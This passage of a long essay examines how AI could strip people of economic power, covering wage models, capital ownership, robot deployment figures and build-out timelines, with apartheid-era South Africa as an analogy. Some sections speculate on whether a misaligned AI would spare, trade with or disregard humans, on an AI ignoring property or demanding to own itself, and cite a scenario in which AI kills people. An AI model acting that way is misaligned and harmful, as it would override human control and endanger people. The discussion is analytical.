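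However, people can delegate decisions without losing power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Voters who let AI run the tax office but could still take it back would not be permanently disempowered. Voters probably would be if the government's forces were automated and its leaders could ignore an election they had lost.

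Drago and Laine accept much of this objection. They think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse and point out that Norway was a stable, well-run democracy before it found oil. They doubt that many countries could become one in time.

### Other motives, and other owners

Rulers also care about things besides revenue, such as prestige, religion and the people they grew up with. Governments already spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never repay the money in taxes on their work. Drago and Laine agree that changing moral ideas and growing wealth helped make states kinder, and that AI would add to that wealth.

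They answer that states compete. A country that used its AI revenue to support its people could fall behind one that spent it all on more AI. This argument is weaker for cheap support than for generous support. In the last column of the table, schools and health care cost less than 2 per cent of output. Spending that much could decide a race between evenly matched rivals, but most countries could probably afford it.

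Fear of revolt can also lead a ruler to spend generously on people. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can stop paying once surveillance and drones make revolt hopeless. The South African government kept funding the homelands for political reasons, but not generously.

The few owners of AI would not necessarily act together. *How to Count AIs* says that where the gains from automation will go is a hard question that depends on many markets, and cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's 2025 paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though they had most of the wealth at the start. So today's owners might not keep their power.

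Competition among owners helps other people only if some owner needs them. South African farmers, mines and factories competed for the same workers, which gave some workers a choice of employers even under the pass laws. AI companies would compete for chips, land and electricity. Their rivalry might make AI cheaper, but it would not give people without jobs anything to bargain with. Divisions within the elite could still help them if one faction wanted their votes to defeat another.

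In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and that in their account society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the most capable systems arrive. He also notes that many historical trends have reversed.

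Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They think people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because increasingly wealthy companies would be shaping both policy and public opinion. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But conflict could end badly for the people losing their jobs, and an early revolt could give a frightened government a reason to automate the police.

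### What the two works propose

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the problem first, by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital, the proportion of big corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. To strengthen people's influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

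They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gave up the economic benefits could end up weaker than one that did not. They also say nobody yet has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Drago and Laine propose remedies to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratize institutions. To avert catastrophes, they want better defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, partly because a disaster would give governments an excuse to centralize control of AI. To diffuse AI, they want tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later AI systems that work for individual users and earn them money. To democratize institutions, they propose campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. They also suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies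 and pays part of the proceeds to citizens.

The plan depends on keeping people useful long enough to carry out the rest of it. When Drago and Laine wrote, METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they calculated, AI would need almost seven years to manage month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would shorten that to about three years. Drago and Laine expect vague tasks that depend on local knowledge to take longer than software. Drago discussed this barrier again in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), along with the approach of Workshop Labs, a company he co-founded.

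Tools that help workers would also face the competition that Drago and Laine describe. If a company can replace an analyst for less than it costs to make her more productive, it has little reason to buy a tool that helps her. Drago and Laine admit that such tools are not a permanent fix.

To address the budget problem, Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, the provider would pay ten cents on every dollar's worth of tokens it sold to final users, and the country where people used the AI would collect the money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to do so. They intend it for a period when people earn less but still do most of the consuming. If AI systems became the main consumers too, governments would have to tax the AI capital itself.

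### Citizenship and the homelands

South Africa's government excluded people from citizenship as well as from work. Once a homeland was "independent", the government could treat unemployment there as another country's problem.

Drago and Laine foresee a similar division between countries. States would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and would lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants. The result could be "a global caste system based on country of birth". Suppose a robot factory abroad replaces a garment worker whose own country has no AI companies. She could not follow the work, and she would have no claim on the factory's taxes. Of the people this view concerns, she most resembles a homeland resident, though no government would have to take away her citizenship to exclude her. A token tax would bring her country some revenue, but not much if its people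 could afford little AI.

People in the homelands also depended on a distant government. They relied on chiefs and officials whom Pretoria paid, but could not vote for the Parliament that approved the money. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar dependence when a state supports people whose taxes it does not need.

Apartheid's planners deliberately excluded people by race and needed a large bureaucracy to do it, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. Its victims might therefore have no single law to campaign against.

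The other difference is that most people today already have the vote, though in some countries it has little effect. Black South Africans lacked it even when the mines and farms depended on their work. Workers in today's democracies could use their votes to secure a legal share of the income from AI while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

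## The view that people would stay useful or be kept anyway

Securing a share of AI's income is less urgent if people's work will keep its value. Some economists think it could, even if AI becomes better than people at everything. Other writers expect work to lose most of its value but think people would survive, and perhaps live well, because a powerful AI would have reasons to spare them or because they would own some of the machines.

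### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, updated from a 2024 post) that people might keep well-paid jobs because AI runs on computing power, which will always be limited. Computing power used for one job can't be used for another at the same time, so its owners would do best to use it where AI is furthest ahead of people, and pay people to do some of the rest.

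An invented example shows what both sides gain. In an hour, an AI using one unit of compute can handle 10 medical appointments or produce 20 engineering designs, while a person can handle 2 appointments or produce 1 design. If each spends half an hour on each task, together they complete 6 appointments and 10.5 designs. If the person instead sees patients for the whole hour, and the AI spends 24 minutes on appointments and 36 on designs, they still complete 6 appointments but produce 12 designs.

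The person is worse at both tasks but has a comparative advantage in medicine, because the person gives up half a design for each appointment, while the AI gives up 2. If they trade at any rate between those two, such as one design per appointment, both do better than they would by working separately.

In the example, an hour of the person's work saves the AI's owner 12 minutes of compute, so the owner will pay no more for it than 12 minutes of compute costs. If compute costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $1, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 for an eight-hour day. The comparative advantage is the same as before, and trading still pays better than making designs alone, but the person may not be able to live on the money.

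Barnett (2025) objects to the whole argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can replace human workers at every task. He argues that comparative advantage shows that people gain from trade, but not that they gain enough to buy food. In an economy that depends on human workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers would die and employers would have to pay more to hire those who remained. Once AI can replace the workers, the lowest possible wage depends on what an AI costs to run, which could be much less than a person's food costs.

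Cheap compute would make many other things cheaper, so $1.60 might buy plenty of software and entertainment. Food would be less likely to become cheap, because growing it takes land and energy that the AI's owners could also use.

### How scarce would the machines be?

Readers told Smith that compute would become almost free. He replied that a society made rich by AI would keep finding valuable uses for compute, which would keep its price up. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that power companies could charge a lot for a kilowatt-hour of electricity if it could run a robot that does a person's job.

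But high prices also encourage companies to build more chips, robots and power stations. If they could do this quickly, competition would push the price of machine work down towards the cost of making one more machine. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post that defends the comparative-advantage argument, imagines robots that cost a twentieth as much as human workers and expects any company that did not use them to go out of business. Smith's answer depends on chips remaining hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

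Barnett expects the lasting shortages to be of things that nobody can make more of, such as land. He uses a standard formula for a country's output:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), and K is other capital (such as factories and roads). If production also needs a fixed amount of land, a and b add up to less than 1. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital raises output only about 500-fold, and the wage falls by half. Better technology could make up for this by doubling what the same labour and capital produce.

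Wages fall slowly in this example, so inventions could easily more than offset the fall for a time. Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after companies start using AGI widely, and fall only when technology approaches its physical limits. They could fall sooner if companies can add AI workers much faster than the factories and railways those workers need. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages dropping below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100.

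Trammell thinks the shortage of natural resources does little to lower wages at present, since only a small share of output goes to pay for them. But he says wages could also fall if investors moved their money out of the tools that people work with and into factories that run without people. Workers would then have less equipment and more competition.

### Horses and tenants

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but it did not save their jobs. According to Smith, feed was getting cheaper, so the larger problem was that horses also took up stable space in cities and a lot of people's time, which had both become more valuable for other purposes. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before. Similarly, some jobs for people might survive, but not enough for everyone who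 wants one.

South African labour tenants lost their place on white-owned farms for a similar reason. Their work was still worth something to a farmer who had bought a tractor, but less than the land they lived on.

Smith thinks people and AI would compete mainly for energy. If AI's owners bid up energy prices far enough, other people might not be able to afford fuel or even food. He points to cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He doubts that governments would let this happen again, and wants laws to limit how much land and energy data centres can take.

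Most people today can own property, and many can vote, which gives them protection that horses never had. South African law denied labour tenants the vote and the right to buy most of the country's land. This made it much easier for farmers to evict them.

### Two models of wages

Economists have modelled when wages would rise and when they would collapse. An early example, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), divides all work into small tasks, from the simplest to the most complex. In the model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that keeps rising. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

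In the model, labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as:

capital ÷ labour > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share only people can do

Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. A unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour, so when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the economy needs more than 9 units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99 per cent it needs more than 99. If investors have not built enough machines by then, some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the return on a unit of capital.

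Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
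| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress on the rest | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The most important assumption is whether there will always be enough tasks that machines can't do yet. If there are, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, however much people invest. Even an endless supply of harder tasks may not keep wages rising if production needs a fixed resource. When Korinek and Suh gave minerals a tenth of output in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years.

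However, the model is a poor guide to how low wages would fall. Trammell points out that its result depends on which numbers Korinek and Suh hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that they had no particular reason to choose the ones they did. He says he confirmed this with Korinek. So the simulations are better evidence that wages could collapse than that workers would end up poor.

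A newer model gives a better outlook for wages, though not for labour's share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, that compute grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

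AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did one kind of this essential work, its supply would stay the same while everything else grew, and the economy would soon be short of it. Using AI for that work as well would then be profitable, so comparative advantage would not reserve any kind of bottleneck work for people alone.

From then on, a worker in a bottleneck job earns:

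wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

People in supplementary work earn less than the compute needed to do their work would cost, because otherwise it would be worth automating their jobs. This is the ceiling on wages from the medical example, in which an hour of a person's work was worth 12 minutes of compute.

Under this rule, wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that machines could one day do 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the top of that range would do less than 10²⁸, a negligible share of all computation.

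Yet Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in a world without AI. He reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so employers outside the zone would have to match what workers could earn inside it. He admits that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI's owners for those resources.

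Many African farmers were once in much the same position as the people in this zone, and could refuse to work for the mines' wages as long as they had enough land. So Restrepo's guarantee depends on people's claim to the land, water and energy they would need to live without AI.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, question whether workers would gain at all. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but today's workers already use machines that make them more productive, so moving from partial to full automation could leave them worse off. Thompson and colleagues also point out that very rich owners of AI might use their political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

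Individual workers could do badly even if average wages held up. If compute is the main constraint, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as companies build more of it. If the main constraint is working out how to automate each job, people could lose much of their pay as soon as someone succeeds. But a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, cited by Thompson and colleagues, estimated that employing people would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

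### Work that people want from people

Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but people still watch human champions. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that no amount of compute could replace, because the audience is paying partly for the human effort. A robot that runs faster than an Olympic sprinter is a different product, so Restrepo's ceiling does not apply to this kind of work.

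Care work is a less certain case. Patients might value a nurse's company because she is a person who can feel for them, but Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that has the skills of the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would insist on a human. He accepts that such a system might cost too much to be practical, in which case people would keep the work.

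Rich customers could pay a lot for human services. Smith suggests that if average income reached $10 million a year, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. But if most people had no other income, this spending would have to come from those who owned the machines. In the invented country where full automation triples output from 100 to 300, owners who received all of it would have to spend a fifth of their income on human services to match the 60 that workers earn today. Much of that money could go to a few famous performers, who can reach millions of people at once, while a carer can look after only a few.

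Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. Companies and rival countries would have an incentive to ignore the limits.

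South Africa's governments reserved skilled jobs for white workers for decades, although employers could have hired Black workers for less. This shows that a state can protect a group's jobs at considerable cost. But the white workers could vote, and the policy protected them at the expense of Black workers, who lacked political power.

### Why spare people who are no use?

The second claim is that people would survive even if their labour was worth nothing. One reason is that keeping them alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space might leave people the whole planet and give up almost none of the energy it could use.

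But the AI would have to make this choice before it had spread into space. Its first factories and power stations would be on Earth, and sparing farmland and oceans could slow it down when growth mattered most. Even if sparing people took few resources, the AI would still need a reason to do it. South Africa's government could have opened a clinic at Dimbaza for very little money, but it cared too little about the families there to do so in the first few years.

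An AI would therefore need a motive to preserve people even if doing so took few resources, and slight concern for them might be enough. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, so even a badly misaligned system might end up caring about people a little. Greenblatt thinks this is likely.

Even if he is right, slight concern might not protect everyone. People's fondness for horses has kept the species going, but in much smaller numbers and on terms their owners decide. An AI that liked having humans around might be content with a few million of them, or with people it had changed to suit itself.

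An AI might also keep people because it could trade with them. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea using the common comparison that humans are to AI as ants are to humans. Ants are small and weak, but if they could do something useful for us, they might free our time for better uses.

But trade has to be worth more to the AI than taking what people have. A human body uses roughly 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. In the medical example, eight hours of a person's work saves the AI 1.6 hours of compute. If an hour of compute takes one kilowatt-hour, the energy in the person's daily food would run the AI for 2.4 hours, which is longer than the work saves, even without counting the land needed to grow the food. Comparative advantage assumes that each side can keep what it owns, and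 an AI that could ignore people's property might do better without them.

Concern for its reputation might restrain an AI. If it expected to deal with other AIs, or with a more powerful one later, it could want to be known for keeping agreements and sparing the weak. This argument works only if those other AIs would find out how it had treated people and would care. They might care only about how it treated its equals.

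South Africa's government cared about its reputation too, because it wanted recognition for the homelands. But it kept moving people for years after *Last Grave at Dimbaza* brought it widespread condemnation, because foreign disapproval did it too little harm to make it stop.

### Living on capital

People who own shares, land or robots can have an income even if no one wants their labour. Trammell expects that after full automation most people would live on returns from investments, even if they started with little, or on redistribution. He argues that taxes could also do less harm than they do now, because high taxes can discourage people from working but would have no such effect on robots.

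This would help people with savings, but those with the most would probably pull further ahead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to make it productive, so its growth has raised wages. His argument could hold in the future if machines could replace those workers.

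For example, if all investments return 20 per cent a year, someone with $20,000 who has to live on the whole $4,000 return never gets richer. Someone with $20 million who spends $1 million of the $4 million return and reinvests the rest doubles their wealth in about five years. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies".

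According to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Economic Forces' reply to Trammell and Patel, the pair see a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Economic Forces also highlights their prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero, and complains that the different parts of the argument are hard to keep track of. In *Dos Capital*, another response, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions.

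One such assumption is that owners can keep what they own. Smith says his argument depends on people owning the AI, and he worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own itself. The families who had to sell their cattle when the state moved them to Sada had also owned some capital. Shares in an AI company are worth more than cattle, but they pay an income only while the people or machines with power respect the owner's claim.

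Public ownership would spread the income more widely. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Everyone would then have some capital without saving for it, but would depend on the state to keep paying them.

### A job, an income and safety

Even if comparative advantage keeps people in work, it does not guarantee that they will earn enough to live on. The doctor, for example, would earn only $1.60 a day. Barnett thinks wages may fall below subsistence but does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

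People can have a job or an income and still be unsafe. A migrant worker from Transkei had a job in the 1970s, but officials could send him away when his contract ended. In the scenario *AI 2027*, unemployed people live in luxury until the AI kills them. A retired teacher in a rich democracy has no job but can live on her pension, and she is fairly safe because she has legal rights and a vote.

Being needed can give workers some safety, but earning a wage does not always mean being needed. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in "the AGI world, we would not be missed." Workers in that world might earn more than any South African miner did and still have less leverage than the miners of 1974, when mine owners could not find enough men.

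## How long AI would still need human hands

The mine owners of 1974 had no machines that could replace the men who had left. An AI that had mastered office work would be in a similar position for as long as it needed people to lay cables, mend pumps and dig copper. How long that lasted would depend on what robots can already do and how fast factories could build more of them once robots could do the rest of this work.

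### The work that AI depends on

Machines already do part of the work of supplying AI with chips, electricity, buildings and raw materials.

| Work | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Process silicon wafers and carry them around the plant | Install, adjust and repair the machines; build new plants |
| Power | Generate electricity and match supply to demand | Build power stations, mend lines, replace worn parts |
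| Construction | Make some parts in factories; dig and lift with a person at the controls | Most work on site |
| Mining | Drive trucks and drill at some large surface mines | Maintenance and most underground work |
| Transport | Drive taxis in some cities; move containers at some ports | Drive most lorries, crew ships, load and unload |
| Repair | Detect some faults | Get to the fault, take the machine apart and fix it |

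Repair may be the last of these jobs to go. A driverless mine stops if nobody can fix its trucks when they break down, and breakdowns differ from one another. According to *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of one of its models, the biggest challenge in robotics is getting a robot to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, which is harder than acrobatics.

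The machinery is less of an obstacle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material. Machines can therefore do skilled physical work under competent control, and Binder expects AI to provide that control.

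### Robots at work in 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, and had installed over 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. The federation (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 factory employees, which implies about 330 million employees. Even in South Korea, which has the most robots per factory employee, there are more than nine employees for each robot.

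Most of these machines repeat a few programmed movements. Humanoid robots attract more attention because they could in principle use the tools, stairs and vehicles that people use, but there are few of them. The federation's first count, for 2025, was 7,000 sales worldwide, excluding consumer and military robots, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) gives 13,317 for the same year, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives about 18,000 for China alone. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) reports that shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026.

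Sales are a poor guide to how much work the robots do. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing humanoids, but the number at each plant was in the single or low double digits.

One of the longest-running deployments is at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia, where Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes since 2024. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article for investors, draws on Agility's stock-market filing and slides, which list three robots at the site and about 98 per cent accuracy "while on-task". That figure excludes time when a robot is not working. Neither Agility nor GXO has said how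 many boxes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to step in.

Agility earned $174,362 in total revenue in the first half of 2026. GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. But GXO has agreed to put Agility's Digit robots in two more warehouses from early 2027, and a repeat order from a paying customer is better evidence that the robots are useful than a video is.

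A wheel-bearing factory in China has published a fuller record. City News Service reports that about a dozen Leju robots handled over 60,000 parts there in a year, with a success rate above 98 per cent, and ran for around 1,000 hours. If 1,000 hours is the total for all the robots, they worked about half as long as one full-time employee does in a year. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker about 15, so one skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in about 250 hours.

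A robot that handles 60 parts an hour with a 98 per cent success rate makes a mistake about every 50 minutes. On a production line, one person could correct the mistakes of many robots. Mistakes are a bigger problem in repair work. If a robot gets each step of a twenty-step repair right 98 per cent of the time and cannot correct its own mistakes, it completes the whole job successfully only about two times in three.

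The robotics company Figure has tested longer tasks in homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It says they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never been in before, compared with 9 per cent without its recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). These are the company's own tests, but the comparison suggests that more data of the right kind helps a great deal.

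Some companies publish much less. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi released a video of humanoids sorting car parts for what it said was an eight-hour shift. According to Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*, a Romanian report, Xiaomi ran parts of the video at up to a hundred times normal speed and gave no figures for parts sorted, errors or human help. But in March it had reported a 90.2 per cent success rate over three hours on a different job, fitting fasteners, and by July it claimed 98 per cent.

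Humanoid robots are already cheap to buy. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and 1X takes orders for a household robot at $20,000. Getting one to do a job costs more. Agility's largest order is worth over $300 million for 1,000 robots on a three-year contract, or about $100,000 per robot per year. That is $50 an hour if a robot works 2,000 hours a year, and about $11 if it runs nonstop. The order comes from a single customer with ties to Agility and depends on Agility meeting technical milestones, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer would pay.

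In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, who runs a company that makes sewing robots, says humanoids can do single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. The other evidence from 2026 fits his description.

### How fast robots could build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that physical production would grow in three stages after AI could do all mental work cheaply. They call the paper a rough research note.

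*The Industrial Explosion* begins with AI directing human workers through wearable cameras and microphones, much as in *AI 2027*. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this could double the average worker's output, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run firms could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Office workers who had lost their jobs could double the number of manual workers. These gains multiply to a twelvefold increase, which they round down to tenfold. In a shorter version of the paper, they say it could happen "within a few years".

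A tenfold gain in output is probably too high an estimate. Some top firms do well because they have better machines or a better location, and AI could not give those to every firm at once. That much output would also need far more steel and electricity than the world now produces. But even a threefold gain would make manual workers more valuable than they are today, so physical labour could be worth most just before robots replace it.

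In the next stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. Hadshar and Davidson estimate how long it would take the number of robots to double, starting with a simple ratio:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year

American manufacturing has capital worth about twice the value it adds each year, so it takes about two years to add value equal to its capital. By one estimate, AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut this to a year or less.

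They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average speed could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. Adding the cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and subtracting the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

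Their main estimate is therefore about a year, although the appendix concludes that the first doublings in the real world would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The final stage is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to double in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed is mostly an analogy with how fast insects and rats breed.

Binder reaches a similar figure by another method. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the labour and nearly all output was reinvested. He finds that it would double in about a year, or well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

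The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hadshar and Davidson credit Binder with suggesting their capital ratio, and both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. No robot in the 2026 deployments comes close to that level of control.

### Counting the doublings

The doubling time gives a rough answer to how long people would stay necessary:

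years = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

This estimate assumes that roughly 2 billion people, somewhat more than half of the world's workers, do mainly physical work, and that one robot replaces one person. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, so about 100,000 robots is a reasonable starting stock. That stock would have to double 14.3 times to reach 2 billion.

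| Robots at the start | Robots needed | Doublings | Years if each takes 1 year | Years if each takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 billion | 14.3 | 14 | 43 |
| 5 million | 2 billion | 8.6 | 9 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 30 million | 8.2 | 8 | 25 |
| 10 million | 30 million | 1.6 | Under 2 | 5 |

If each doubling takes three times as long, so does the whole process. Starting with more robots matters less than one might expect. Starting with 5 million instead of 100,000 would save fewer than six doublings, and having the robots work three shifts would save 1.6 more.

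The 5 million in the table are today's industrial robots, most of which could not switch to mending a roof. The 30 million represents Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. The gap between 30 million and 2 billion matters to everyone else because an AI might stop needing most people's labour decades before robots could do all of it.

These years begin only when robots can do the full range of physical jobs, and nobody knows when that will be. At present the number of industrial robots is growing much more slowly. It rose by 9 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would double about every eight years, and growing from 5 million to 2 billion would take nearly seventy years.

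Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Hadshar and Davidson think the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, the 14-year path would shrink to under six years and the 43-year path to about 17. But by the end of the faster path, the number of robots would be doubling every three weeks, while a new factory now takes one to two years to build. Some part of the supply chain would probably limit growth well before then.

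### Why it could take decades, or only a few years

A long transition is plausible partly because data on physical work are scarce. AI learned to write from text that people had already put online, but there is no comparable record of physical tasks such as freeing a rusted valve. At the Chinese bearing factory, the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and then had to cope with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years from skilled jobs in car production such as fitting wiring.

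Robots also need parts that few companies make. Elon Musk has said that almost every component of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is new and has no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report. Sacra's *Figure AI*, an investor profile, describes how Figure redesigned its robot's forearm and wrist electronics after a pilot at a BMW plant. Such problems appear only after months of use, and an AI could not discover all of them in a simulation.

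In Binder's own model, growth starts slowly. Machine tools would be scarce, so investors would bid up their price, and factories might hire more people for a while. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two to double again. Mining worries him less, because it is only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without stopping growth.

Regulation could add years, for instance by requiring a person on every building site. Binder thinks such rules could delay the build-out but not prevent it, since a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that did not. China has already put robotics at the centre of its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill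 discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

The case for a short period depends on AI doing the engineering. Millions of copies could work at once on designs for hands, motors and factories. Today's methods may also be a poor guide to what machines would need, since engineers designed them around human hands and wages. For example, a machine with a drill built into its arm would not need to grip one.

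Governments could also convert factories, as the United States did in 1942 when it stopped making civilian cars and used the plants for tanks and aircraft engines. Binder notes that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity switched to robots, at one robot per vehicle, it would produce about 9 million a year, and the last row of the table would apply soon afterwards. This would work only if the robots were already good enough and somebody could supply the new parts.

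Binder also addresses jobs that robots cannot do. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His arithmetic assumes that people can relocate and retrain, which would be hard for a 60-year-old clerk if the work were in a copper mine. By the same arithmetic, the economy could grow enormously while still depending on people for one task in 20.

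Machines replaced workers more slowly and less completely in South Africa. The number of tractors doubled about every five and a half years between 1918 and 1970, but a tractor could not pick tomatoes, so farmers kept sending for workers at harvest. The gold mines were still taking on South African workers in the 1970s, so a man who lost his place on a farm could sometimes get a contract underground, if officials let him. General-purpose robots could remove that alternative, because a robot that learned farm work could learn mining too, and every other robot could have the same software within hours.

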